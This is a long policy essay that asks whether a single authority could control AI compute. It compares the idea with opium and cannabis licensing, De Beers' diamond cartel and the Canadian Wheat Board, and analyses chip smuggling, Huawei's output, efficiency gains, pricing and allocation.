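Governments have licensed hazardous goods for decades. Article 23 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs requires a country that lets farmers grow poppies for opium to control the crop through a government agency, and only one if its constitution permits. The agency chooses the plots, licenses the farmers and states in each licence how much land they may use. Farmers must deliver their whole crop to the agency, which must take possession within four months of the harvest. The agency also has the sole right to trade opium wholesale, with some exceptions for medicines and manufacturers' stocks.

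This licence is more complete than any of the AI drafts because it specifies a trigger, a location, a quantity and a deadline. Yet a lot of opium still reached the illegal market in India, the only country that legally exports raw opium. Indian farmers who deliver less than a minimum yield can lose their licences, but a farmer with a good harvest can meet the minimum and sell the rest illegally. Letizia Paoli and three colleagues estimated in 2009 that 200 to 300 tons may have been diverted in most years, which would have made India one of the world's largest sources of illicit opium.

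Compute has the same weakness, because utilisation varies, as yields do. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s reports 30% utilisation over 145 days but achieves 50%, it leaves 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP unreported, which an accurate chip count wouldn't reveal.

Turkey had much more success by changing the product. It banned poppy growing in 1971, then allowed it again in 1974 on condition that farmers leave the pods uncut. The state buys the dried pods for factories that extract the morphine. Traffickers find pods bulky and hard to process, and very little was diverted after the change. The closest equivalent for compute would be renting out access to inspected machines instead of selling chips.

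The Indian evidence on access concerns patients more than researchers. Medical use of morphine in India fell by around 97% between 1985 and 1997, after a strict new drug law led states to demand several permits from different offices for each supply. The national agency produced plenty of opium throughout. In 2014 India's parliament amended the law so that one state office could give the approval. In this case a single office improved access, because previously any one of several offices could block a hospital's supply by refusing a permit.

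### One legal grower of research cannabis

From 1968 the University of Mississippi grew cannabis for research under a federal contract, and for about half a century the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) licensed no other grower to supply researchers. The DEA argued that having one grower made diversion easier to prevent. The small, guarded farm was easy to watch, and the monopoly protected its crop, but it did almost nothing about the wider market, where illegal growers, and later state-licensed ones, supplied millions of Americans.

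It worked badly for research. Until 2015, scientists without federal funding needed an additional government review. The Food and Drug Administration cleared a study of cannabis for traumatised veterans in 2011, but treatment didn't begin until 2017. Researchers at the University of Colorado found that the government's cannabis was much weaker than what dispensaries sold, so experiments with it provided little information about what people were using.

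Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to become a second grower of marijuana for research. An administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA refused in 2009, and Craker lost in a federal appeals court in 2013. He had a right of appeal, but the whole process took twelve years and the agency could overrule the first judge. In 2016 the DEA invited more growers to apply and then approved none of them for almost five years.

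The government argued in part that the Single Convention, which applies the opium rules to cannabis, required tight central control. But the treaty calls for a single agency to license growers and buy their crops, and doesn't limit the country to one grower. The DEA adopted that arrangement in a December 2020 rule and approved the first new growers in 2021. In 2022 Congress added the clause that Craker had lacked, which gives the DEA 60 days from receiving a complete application for cannabis research to approve it or ask for more information.

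## Whether one channel can hold the supply of compute

A compute authority's licences would matter only while *outside supply*, the compute developers can get without going through the authority, stayed small. Otherwise, the authority could end up like the government's cannabis farm in Mississippi, which has a secure supply of its own while most users get their cannabis elsewhere.

The diamond company De Beers is a good test case because it kept outside supply small for most of the twentieth century and then lost control of it. *Continuity and Change in the International Diamond Market* (Spar, 2006) suggests that the cartel De Beers led may be the most successful and longest-lasting in the world. De Beers was a private company that relied on contracts and money, whereas a compute authority would also have legal power, at least in the countries that set it up.

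### How De Beers ran the market

De Beers took over the mines around Kimberley, South Africa, in 1888. But prospectors kept finding diamonds in other countries, so it couldn't control the market by mining alone. Through the 1980s its own operations produced about 45% of the world's rough diamonds by value, but it controlled about 80%, according to *Rough Diamond Auctions* (2014). The difference came from other producers who had agreed to sell through De Beers.

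Kretschmer (1998), in *De Beers and Beyond*, describes how its marketing arm, the Central Selling Organisation (CSO), handled the stones:

1. Producers signed exclusive contracts with the CSO, which made outside deals practically impossible.
2. Each year De Beers decided how many diamonds to sell in total. It promised to buy a fixed percentage of that total from each producer, and charged a fee of 10 to 20%.
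3. Ten times a year, the CSO invited selected dealers to London for sales called "sights". It offered each dealer a package at a set price, with no haggling. Few refused, because De Beers might not invite them again.
4. When demand was weak, De Beers bought the excess and stockpiled it. As a matter of principle, it never lowered its prices.

Producers got a steady income and dealers got stones that kept rising in price. But a producer could earn more by selling extra stones on the side at the prices De Beers was propping up, without paying the fee, so the arrangement needed punishments to deter such sales.

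### Who could be punished

In the 1970s, high inflation led Israeli dealers to hoard diamonds as a store of value. De Beers worried that the dealers would sell their stocks all at once. It added a surcharge to its prices and could withdraw it without notice, so hoarders risked a sudden loss. It also threatened to cut the dealers' allocations by 20%. When neither measure worked, it expelled Israeli dealers from the sights. They gave in and sold their stocks, but in the late 1970s a quarter of the workers in Israel's diamond industry lost their jobs.

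Zaire left De Beers's Central Selling Organisation because it thought the fees were too high. Zaire produced less than 3% of the world's diamonds, and De Beers had a large stockpile, so De Beers was able to release similar stones at much lower prices. Zaire's revenue collapsed, and it rejoined on worse terms.

The Soviet Union was too big for De Beers to treat this way. It produced 20 to 30% of the world's diamonds, and De Beers is believed to have paid it up to 10% more than other producers. When cheap, high-quality Russian stones flooded Antwerp in 1984, De Beers punished only the dealers who had bought them and offered to buy the Soviet Union's whole output. In 1985 it also had to pay its loyal suppliers 7.5% more to keep them from following the Russians.

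### How the suppliers left

In 1990 De Beers lent the Soviet Union $1 billion in return for exclusive rights to sell its new production for five years. Shor (2005), in *A Review of the Political and Economic Forces Shaping Today's Diamond Industry*, describes the gaps in the agreement, which didn't cover a government stockpile worth an estimated $3 billion or "technical" stones for industrial use, and didn't define which Russian polishing firms counted as domestic. Some of these firms did little more than polish a small window onto a rough stone before exporting it as "polished". An estimated $5 billion of rough diamonds leaked into the market in the mid-1990s. A compute licence could have similar gaps, like the exemption for recommender systems in the US export rule of November 2026.

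A truce in Angola's civil war also allowed thousands of independent miners to start digging for diamonds. De Beers reportedly spent $600 million on their stones in 1996 alone to keep them off the market. This annoyed the owners of Argyle, a huge Australian mine that produced mostly small, low-quality diamonds, because De Beers was cutting its purchases from them while supporting the price of the larger stones from Angola.

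Argyle stopped selling through De Beers in 1996. Prices for the kinds of stones it sold fell sharply, and its sales and profits suffered, much as Zaire's had. But Argyle stayed out because it could sell to the Indian cutting industry, which Kretschmer notes was by then processing about 95% of its rough stones. When the Ekati mine opened in Canada in 1998, its owner agreed to sell only 35% of its output through De Beers, and ended that arrangement three years later.

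By then De Beers's stockpile had grown to $4.8 billion, not far below the value of all the rough diamonds sold worldwide in 1993. *An Era of Sweeping Change in Diamond and Colored Stone Production Markets* (2010) says that stockpiling had consumed considerable cash in the 1990s. In 2000 De Beers gave up trying to look after the whole market and, according to *CSO RIP*, an article in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, decided to look after only the part it sold to. It closed its African buying offices and sold off the stockpile over the next few years.

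| Date | De Beers's share of the rough diamond market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 20th century | 75–80% | *Rough Diamond Auctions* |
| 1993 | About 80% by value | Shor |
| 1998 | 65–75% | Kretschmer |
| 2000 | About two-thirds | JCK |
| Start of the 21st century | About 50% by value | Shor |
| 2003 | 65% by value, 55% by volume | *Rough Diamond Auctions* |
| 2012 | About 40% by value, 29% by volume | *Rough Diamond Auctions* |

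The figures for the early 2000s differ, perhaps because some measure what De Beers sold and others what its mines produced, but the decline over the whole period is clear.

### How much leakage is too much

De Beers did very well with a fifth of the market outside its control. It let its contracted producers sell a few stones on the open market so it could see what prices they fetched. Having a fifth of supply outside its control narrows a seller's margins but still leaves it a lot of influence over prices.

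An authority that wants to prevent dangerous training runs can tolerate much less compute outside its control, because a single cluster may be enough for one. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip), judging by figures below from the research organisation Epoch AI. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan, takes about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days. That is 1.3% of the 2025 total, so an authority that controlled 98% of the world's compute could still miss such a run. Its market share therefore matters less than the size of the largest cluster someone could assemble outside its control.

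### Diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts haven't tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. Other estimates are lower but overlap with this range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI cites the newsletter ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Trade statistics also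 point to large flows. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Even the low estimate would be enough chips for a training run at Forethought's limit, and the median number of chips could finish one in 44 days. No single developer is known to have all of these chips, and many of the reported sales involved only a few hundred. But a tenth of the median number in one building could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 44 days. A few leaks could supply a cluster of that size. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the compute in the diversion cases that Epoch AI lists.

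Export controls encourage some of the smuggling, because stricter controls make each smuggled chip worth more, just as De Beers's high prices made it more profitable to sell diamonds outside its channel. After the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months.

### Chips from other makers

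A body that controlled only Nvidia's chips would miss a large supply of compute, even from American companies. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An American law could cover TPUs as easily as Nvidia's chips. Chinese chips are harder to control because their makers, factories and most of their customers are in China.

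Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about 4% for 2026 and expects 2% in 2027, even on what it calls very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production.

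Huawei struggles with both the quality and quantity of its chips. Its Ascend 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits only about half as many transistors in the same area as TSMC. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Half of the chips it will make in 2026 are designed to use slower memory and to handle one stage of running models, not to train them. Much of the rest depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, or that smugglers have brought in since. The stockpile will probably run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

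Software is another obstacle. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that DeepSeek has since released tools to make Ascend chips easier to use, which may reduce the problem.

Huawei looks much stronger if one counts chips sold in China. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) cites estimates by IDC, a market research firm, that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the market, and Huawei 572,000, or 28%. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend has already overtaken Nvidia, but he admits that Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers. These figures show how far Nvidia has lost the Chinese market, but they are a poor measure of China's compute because a unit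 count treats weak and strong chips alike.

A small share of a fast-growing total can still be a large amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre. In theory it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, although weaker software would slow it down. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but its output that year would equal more than half of the world's total compute at the end of 2025.

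### A threshold that loses force

De Beers never had to worry that jewellers would learn to make the same ring from a ninth of the diamond. AI developers do something similar as their training methods improve. If a given level of ability takes an amount of compute C today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs

C ÷ gᵗ

At Scher and colleagues' factor of three per year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. Goldstein and Salib's figure for training costs implies a factor of about 2.8 per year, which gives 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true rate is hard to measure and may change, so the table also shows two hypothetical rates, one slower and one much faster.

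| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²² |

*FLOP needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today*

As training becomes more efficient, a developer needs fewer chips from outside the licensed channel. Completing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match the result with about 3,250 H100s after two years and 360 after four. A smuggler who could never have supplied 29,000 chips might quite easily supply 360, and newer chips would reduce the number further.

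Outsiders would benefit less than this if the best methods stayed secret, or if some of them worked well only in very large runs. Licensed developers would also use the new methods and would probably stay ahead. But an authority that wanted to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability would have to track many more clusters each time it lowered its threshold.

### Training over distant sites

Outside supply is less useful if it is scattered, because slow links between sites hold up training. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, a full set of updates is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send from one site to another over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the chips compute for 10 seconds before every exchange, they are idle 94% of the time.

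The sites could instead train separately for 500 steps and then combine their results. They would compute for 5,000 seconds and exchange data for 160, so the chips would be working 97% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the combined model may learn less from the same amount of compute.

How well this works at the frontier is uncertain. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, describes a Chinese network that connects 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure deserves scepticism until someone independent has measured it on a large training run.

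If distant sites could train a model together efficiently, an authority couldn't rely on looking for large buildings. The 360 chips in the earlier example could be split into 23 clusters, each small enough to go unmonitored under the MIRI treaty. The American export rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres together if they operate as one, but it isn't clear that this covers sites that exchange data only every hour and a half.

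### Why a stockpile wouldn't help

De Beers dealt with outside supply mainly by buying it and locking it up. This worked because a diamond put in a vault in 1985 was just as good in 1995. A compute authority couldn't do the same with computing time, because leaving chips idle this year gives it nothing extra to release next year.

The authority could stockpile the chips themselves, but their computing power would soon be small relative to new sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a stockpile equal to one year's sales would equal 40% of a year's sales one year later and 16% after two. The authority would have to keep buying enormous numbers of chips to maintain its influence. Chinese companies' stockpiles of memory chips show that hoarding can still get an outsider through a year or two of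 restrictions.

Flooding the market, as De Beers did to punish Zaire, suits a compute authority even less, because an authority trying to limit dangerous training would have to punish defectors by making more compute available. The closest equivalent today would be selling Nvidia's chips in China to take customers from Huawei. Beijing can block this by restricting imports, as it did with the H20. Huawei also sells mostly at home, whereas Zaire depended on foreign buyers. Xu's argument for Chinese chips is that their supply is guaranteed, even though they are less powerful, and every new American restriction makes that argument more persuasive.

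Expelling a disloyal customer would work better with chips than it did with diamonds. An Israeli dealer who lost access to the sights still had diamonds that kept their value, but a developer who loses access to new chips has hardware that falls further behind each year. The threat of expulsion therefore gives the authority a strong hold over companies that need to stay at the frontier, but much less over someone who wants to train one dangerous model on the chips they already have.

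### Whether chips are easier to control than diamonds

A good argument that one channel could hold the supply of compute is that few companies can make advanced chips. De Beers needed contracts with other producers to raise its share of the diamond market from 45% to 80%, while TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips in its own factories.

New competitors also appear more slowly in chipmaking than in diamond mining. A mining company that found a rich deposit could start selling diamonds within a decade, as happened in Canada. Making leading-edge chips requires a country to master many difficult processes at once, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Measured by output, Huawei's position in the chip market is much closer to Zaire's in the diamond market than to the Soviet Union's.

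But TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan and ASML is Dutch, so an American authority would still need other governments to cooperate, much as De Beers needed its suppliers. Controlling the factories also wouldn't give it control of the chips that have already left them. Ownership of those chips is also quite concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% would be about 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 20 clusters that could each reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

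The concentration of chipmaking therefore makes a high compute threshold much easier to enforce than a low one. For the next few years, an authority with the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands could probably keep outsiders from matching the largest training runs, which use huge numbers of the newest chips. Keeping everyone below a fixed limit such as 10²⁶ FLOP would be far harder, since Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia may already have enough chips to exceed it.

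## What the body could do with prices and allocation

A compute authority that held most of the supply could charge more for compute than it costs to provide. How much more depends on whether buyers could do without it or get it from someone else. The usual economic model has one dominant seller that sets the price and many small rivals that take it as given. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, derive this markup with calculus, but tracing the effects of a 1% price rise gives the same answer.

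Let *s* be the authority's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their total purchases by *e*% and outside suppliers increase their sales by *f*%. Economists call *e* and *f* the elasticities of demand and of outside supply.

1. The authority raises its price by 1%. Buyers purchase e% less in total, and outsiders sell f% more.
2. The authority has only a fraction s of the market, so the drop in total purchases costs it e/s per cent of its own sales.
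3. Outsiders have the other 1 − s, so their extra sales cost it a further f(1 − s)/s per cent.
4. The authority's sales therefore fall by E = e/s + f(1 − s)/s per cent.
5. It earns 1% more on what it still sells, but loses its margin on E% of its sales. A seller that wants the most profit stops raising the price when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

margin = 1/E = s ÷ [e + f(1 − s)]

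The margin is the share of the price that exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. If e and f are both 1, an authority with 90% of the market has a best margin of about 82%, and one with 60% has a best margin of about 43%. If a chip-hour cost $1 to supply, the first would charge $5.50 and the second $1.75.

| Authority's share | Outsiders can't expand (f = 0) | f = 1 | Outsiders expand easily (f = 3) |
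|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 14% |

*Most profitable margin as a share of the price, with e = 1*

These elasticities are only illustrative. They cannot be measured, because nobody sells frontier compute through a single channel. They would also change with the price. For a seller with no rivals and e = 1, the formula gives a margin of 100%, which means the seller would always gain by raising its price further, whereas real buyers would eventually stop buying.

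The model also ignores time, which is a serious omission for chips. Outsiders can't add much supply in the first year or two because chip factories take years to build, so f probably starts near zero and rises later. An authority that charged $5.50 because it had no serious competition would help pay for Huawei's next factory. The model also assumes that all compute is alike and that every buyer pays the same price.

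### Who collects the scarcity value

An authority set up for safety might not care about its profit margin, but limiting the quantity of compute raises its value whatever the motive. Suppose developers rent 100 million chip-hours a month at $2 each, and the authority cuts the total to 80 million. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, buyers would pay $2.50. Someone will collect the extra 50 cents per chip-hour, which totals $40 million a month.

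If private providers charge the market price, they get the money. If the authority sells the compute at $2.50 per chip-hour, the treasury gets it, much as the US government takes 25% of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. If the authority holds the price at $2, the developers it chooses to supply save 50 cents per chip-hour. For the 145-day run in the licensing example, which needs 347 million chip-hours, that saving would be about $174 million, so a developer would spend a lot on lobbying to be chosen.

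A body that seeks revenue would still behave differently from one that seeks safety. It would sell to a reckless developer who paid well. If new outside supply appeared, it would cut its price and sell more, whereas a safety authority that did this would be loosening its own limit.

A safety authority could also limit large training runs while leaving other uses of compute alone. Chips freed from those runs would be available for running models, and ordinary users might pay less to rent compute. All the scarcity value would be in the permits for large runs.

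### Dividing 100,000 chips among 20 developers

Once the authority holds the price below what buyers would pay, it needs another way to choose among them. Each obvious method favours somebody, and people can cheat at all of them.

| Method | Who tends to gain | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Applicants with staff to file early | Ask for more than needed, then sell the surplus |
| Equal shares | Small developers | Register several companies |
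| Expert review | Established teams known to the reviewers | Exaggerate the project, or choose friendly reviewers |
| Auction | The richest developers, and the treasury | Agree with other bidders to keep bids low |
| Official discretion | Whoever officials favour | Lobbying, favours and bribes |

In Singh's *India's AI compute race*, Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, argues that allocating compute first come, first served favours institutions that already know how to write proposals. He would give researchers in fields such as safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and give startups more if their first results were good. This brings back expert review at the second stage, because someone has to judge the results.

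Dividing chips equally among many developers would slow each one's frontier training. If 20 developers each got 5,000 of the authority's 100,000 H100s, each would need about 590 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, would instead concentrate India's subsidised chips on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much at the frontier. That makes sense for a government that wants a national champion. An authority that wanted fewer frontier runs might prefer equal shares, as long as developers couldn't pool them.

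An auction at least reveals the scarcity value of compute and gives it to the public. But a rich developer might buy chips it doesn't need to keep them from a competitor, and the few companies that can afford a frontier run could easily collude. The price also doesn't reflect danger. The authority would have to check safety first, let only those who passed bid, limit how much any one of them could hold, and perhaps reserve a share for universities. This arrangement probably leaves officials the least room for favouritism, although the safety check would still involve judgement.

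### How the Canadian Wheat Board sold wheat

The Canadian Wheat Board is the best-documented case of a single desk setting both prices and quantities. *State Trading Deregulation and Prairie Durum Wheat Production* (Carter and Ferguson, 2019) describes how the board handled durum, the wheat used for pasta. For over 70 years, farmers in western Canada could sell durum for export or human consumption only through the board.

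A farmer offered the board a quantity of grain, the board announced how much it would accept, and during the year it called for deliveries. The farmer got a first payment on delivery, based on grade. The board pooled the year's revenue from each kind of grain, deducted its costs, and paid out the rest about five months after the crop year ended. Everyone who had delivered the same grade got the same price, before freight. If the first payments exceeded what the pool had earned, the federal government covered the loss.

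Farmers near the border could sometimes find a better price in the United States. To get it, they had to go through the *buyback*, in which they sold their wheat to the board on paper, bought it back at the board's asking price, and then received an export licence. They gained only if the American buyer paid more than that asking price. A sole seller of compute would need a similar rule for Google, which could otherwise use its own chips without dealing with the authority.

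Pooling protected farmers from selling on a day when prices were low, but it didn't guarantee that they could sell. In 2009–10 the board accepted 40% of the durum that farmers offered under the first round of contracts. Farmers offered the rest again, and the board accepted 20% of it, or 12% of the original amount. They had to store the remaining 48% or sell it cheaply as animal feed. Carter and Ferguson think the board stopped accepting deliveries because it feared a deficit in the pool.

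Pooling also hid useful information. Grain elevators had to accept durum even in wet districts where it grew badly, and couldn't use prices to persuade farmers there to plant something else. Similarly, if a compute authority charged everyone the year's average price, developers who could wait for a quiet month would have no reason to, and the authority would need a rule to decide who went first in busy months.

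### Did farmers earn more?

Two teams of economists studied this question in 1996 and disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Daryl Kraft, Hartley Furtan and Ed Tyrchniewicz examined 20,000 of the board's sales contracts from 1980 to 1994. They estimated that it had earned farmers C$13.35 a tonne more than competing sellers would have, or $265 million a year (The Western Producer, *Single-desk sales more valuable, say ag economists*, 1996). They also credited the board with saving $5.53 a tonne in marketing costs (The Western Producer, *CWB study ‘compelling’*).

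Their explanation was price discrimination. The board could charge millers who particularly wanted Canadian wheat more than it charged others. With several Canadian sellers, those millers could have bought from another one for less. *Can the Canadian Wheat Board Extract Monopoly Rents?* (Furtan, Kraft and Tyrchniewicz, 1999), the journal version, adds that the board charged more when good wheat was scarce and earned a premium by avoiding markets where subsidised exports were on sale.

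Colin Carter and Al Loyns calculated that the single desk cost farmers at least $20 a tonne and taxpayers another $5.50 a tonne on wheat, according to The Western Producer's *Farmers still in business despite ‘inefficient’ CWB* (1996). The two teams' estimates differ by nearly $39 a tonne, or about $770 million a year on the tonnage that the $265 million figure implies. The board commissioned the favourable study, and the Alberta government, which wanted farmers to be free to sell elsewhere, commissioned the critical one.

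The teams were partly measuring different things. Kraft and his colleagues concentrated on what foreign buyers paid. Carter and Loyns looked for waste, such as poor signals about what to grow, and top-grade grain that the board gave to customers who had ordered a lower grade. The board called some of these claims "glaring errors" and said customers paid for any better grain they received. Carter and Loyns also counted $1.75 a tonne in administration costs. In The Western Producer's *CWB no costlier than other marketing systems*, the economist Schmitz replied that private grain companies have to pay for administration too.

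Schmitz also said that anyone who thinks farmers are better off without the board has to argue from costs, since a monopoly seller can surely get a higher price. He is right to look at costs, but wrong to treat the higher price as certain. The formula above gives a seller with a fifth of the market a best margin of only 11% when e and f are both 1. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Ending The Wheat Board's Monopoly*, Richard Pedde and Loyns argue that the board's shrinking share of world trade left it with little market power.

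The board's best answer is that the simple model ignores how Canadian wheat differed from other wheat. Lavoie (2005), in *Price discrimination in the context of vertical differentiation*, used confidential monthly prices for exports to four markets between 1982 and 1994. She found that the board charged different markets different prices, and that it could do so because its wheat was of higher quality than American wheat. But Canada's strict rules on which varieties farmers could grow helped produce that quality, so some of the premium might have survived without a single desk.

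*Canadian Wheat Board Performance Benchmarking* (Pedde 2007) shows how much the board's measured performance depends on the price used for comparison. If wheat sells for $4 a bushel every day except one, when it falls to $3, and the board sells the whole crop that day for $3.50, it gains 50 cents a bushel against that day's price but loses almost 50 cents against the year's average. The board's method compared prices only on the days it made sales, so bad timing didn't count against it.

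Pedde, a grain farmer himself, compared the board's payments with average prices in Montana over five crop years and found no grain for which the board did consistently better. For its strongest product, high-protein spring wheat, the board's payments averaged about $1 a tonne more than Montana prices, ranging from $9 more to $13.59 less. For 2000–01 the board claimed an advantage of $10.49 a tonne, while Pedde's method gives a shortfall of $6.74. He didn't adjust for subsidies on either side of the border, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

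These studies make it fairly likely that the board got higher prices from some customers, but they leave it doubtful that farmers gained overall. The question was harder to settle because outsiders needed the board's permission to see its actual sales data. The board pointed out on its *Hot topics* web page that Carter and Loyns hadn't used those data. A compute authority that kept its prices and allocations confidential would be just as hard to judge.

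### After the single desk

Canada's Conservative government passed a law in December 2011 that ended the Wheat Board's single desk on 1 August 2012. NiCHE's *Changing the Wheat Board, Part III* (2012) notes that farmers in Ontario and Quebec had been free to sell elsewhere all along. The board continued as an optional buyer, with five years of federal guarantees for its pools.

Carter and Ferguson estimate that farmers then planted about 15% more durum, or 700,000 acres. This before-and-after comparison allows for weather and prices, but something else that changed around 2012 could explain part of the increase. They also find that durum moved toward the drier areas that suit it. This result is more convincing because it compares districts within the same year.

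Farmers did not receive all of the gains. *The Economic Impacts of Elevated Export Basis Levels on Western Canadian Grain* (Gray, 2015) found that the gap between port and farm prices had widened in the next three crop years, and attributed this to a shortage of export capacity. As Alberta Farmer Express' *Prairie farmers seek answers to the $6.5 billion question* explains, people took Gray's estimate of $6.5 billion in lost revenue as the cost of abolishing the board, although the study never mentions the board and includes crops the board never controlled.

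Still, when nobody managed the shortage, grain companies may have captured some of the scarcity value. Later research cited by Carter and Ferguson blames the wide gaps partly on the companies' stronger bargaining position, since they could pay less when farmers had more grain than the system could export. Under the board, farmers with surplus durum in 2009–10 had been left with unsold grain. The board had also helped decide who got railway wagons, according to *A Study of the Canadian Wheat Board's Role in Grain Transportation* (Tyrchniewicz, Gray and colleagues, 1998). Ending a single desk for compute could similarly leave the profits from scarcity with whoever owned the data centres and power connections.

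### Cheap compute in India

Governments already allocate some compute, though on a much smaller scale than a frontier authority would. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission pays private providers to offer chips through a central portal at around ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. The portal lists more than 38,000 graphics processors. Startups, researchers and government bodies apply for a number of hours, and large requests get an extra review.

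By March 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had approved 190 projects, of which government entities had 78, startups and other small companies 76, and researchers and students 36, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. Government entities had the most projects, even though the scheme was meant to help outsiders. These counts don't measure how many hours each group got.

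ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that 237 projects had been approved for a total of 9.3 million chip-hours by August, an average of about 39,000 each. If those were all H100 hours that would otherwise cost $3 each, the average project would be getting a subsidy of about $90,000. The approved hours together would occupy 38,000 chips for only ten days and supply about 13% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. It isn't clear whether the total includes hours for the 20 home-grown foundation models that the government also supports, which might need far more.

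In October, providers in the scheme were looking abroad for customers, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Two weeks later, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI companies struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both can be true if the companies need different chips, larger clusters or faster approval than the portal offers, in which case a low official price wouldn't help them.

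The United States and Europe also pool publicly funded computing power, through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and EuroHPC. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats such schemes as possible *commons*, resources whose users help to write and enforce the rules. This works for some fisheries and irrigation systems, where users watch each other because anyone who takes too much leaves less for the rest. Researchers sharing a supercomputer are in a similar position. Frontier developers would also watch each other closely, but if they wrote the rules of a compute authority, they would be tempted to keep newcomers out.

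### How Nvidia and the clouds choose

Private companies allocate most of the world's AI compute. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, finds that demand often exceeds supply. Suppliers ration compute partly through prices, as the 35% rise in H100 rental prices in 2026 suggests. They also ration it through long contracts, investments and their own preferences about whom to serve first.

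Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, all of which want its chips. Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, argues in the online magazine ProMarket that Nvidia therefore has a reason to supply them before their competitors. She knows of no public evidence that it has done so. She also claims that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require this, which seems too strong. A large customer that Nvidia kept waiting could turn to Google's chips or design its own, and Nvidia's managers could reasonably decide that the customer's business was worth more than Nvidia's stake in one of the customer's rivals.

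Cloud companies use investment to win customers. The commission found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic came with commitments from the AI companies to spend on the investor's cloud. A smaller provider with equally good machines can't compete for that business unless it can also invest billions.

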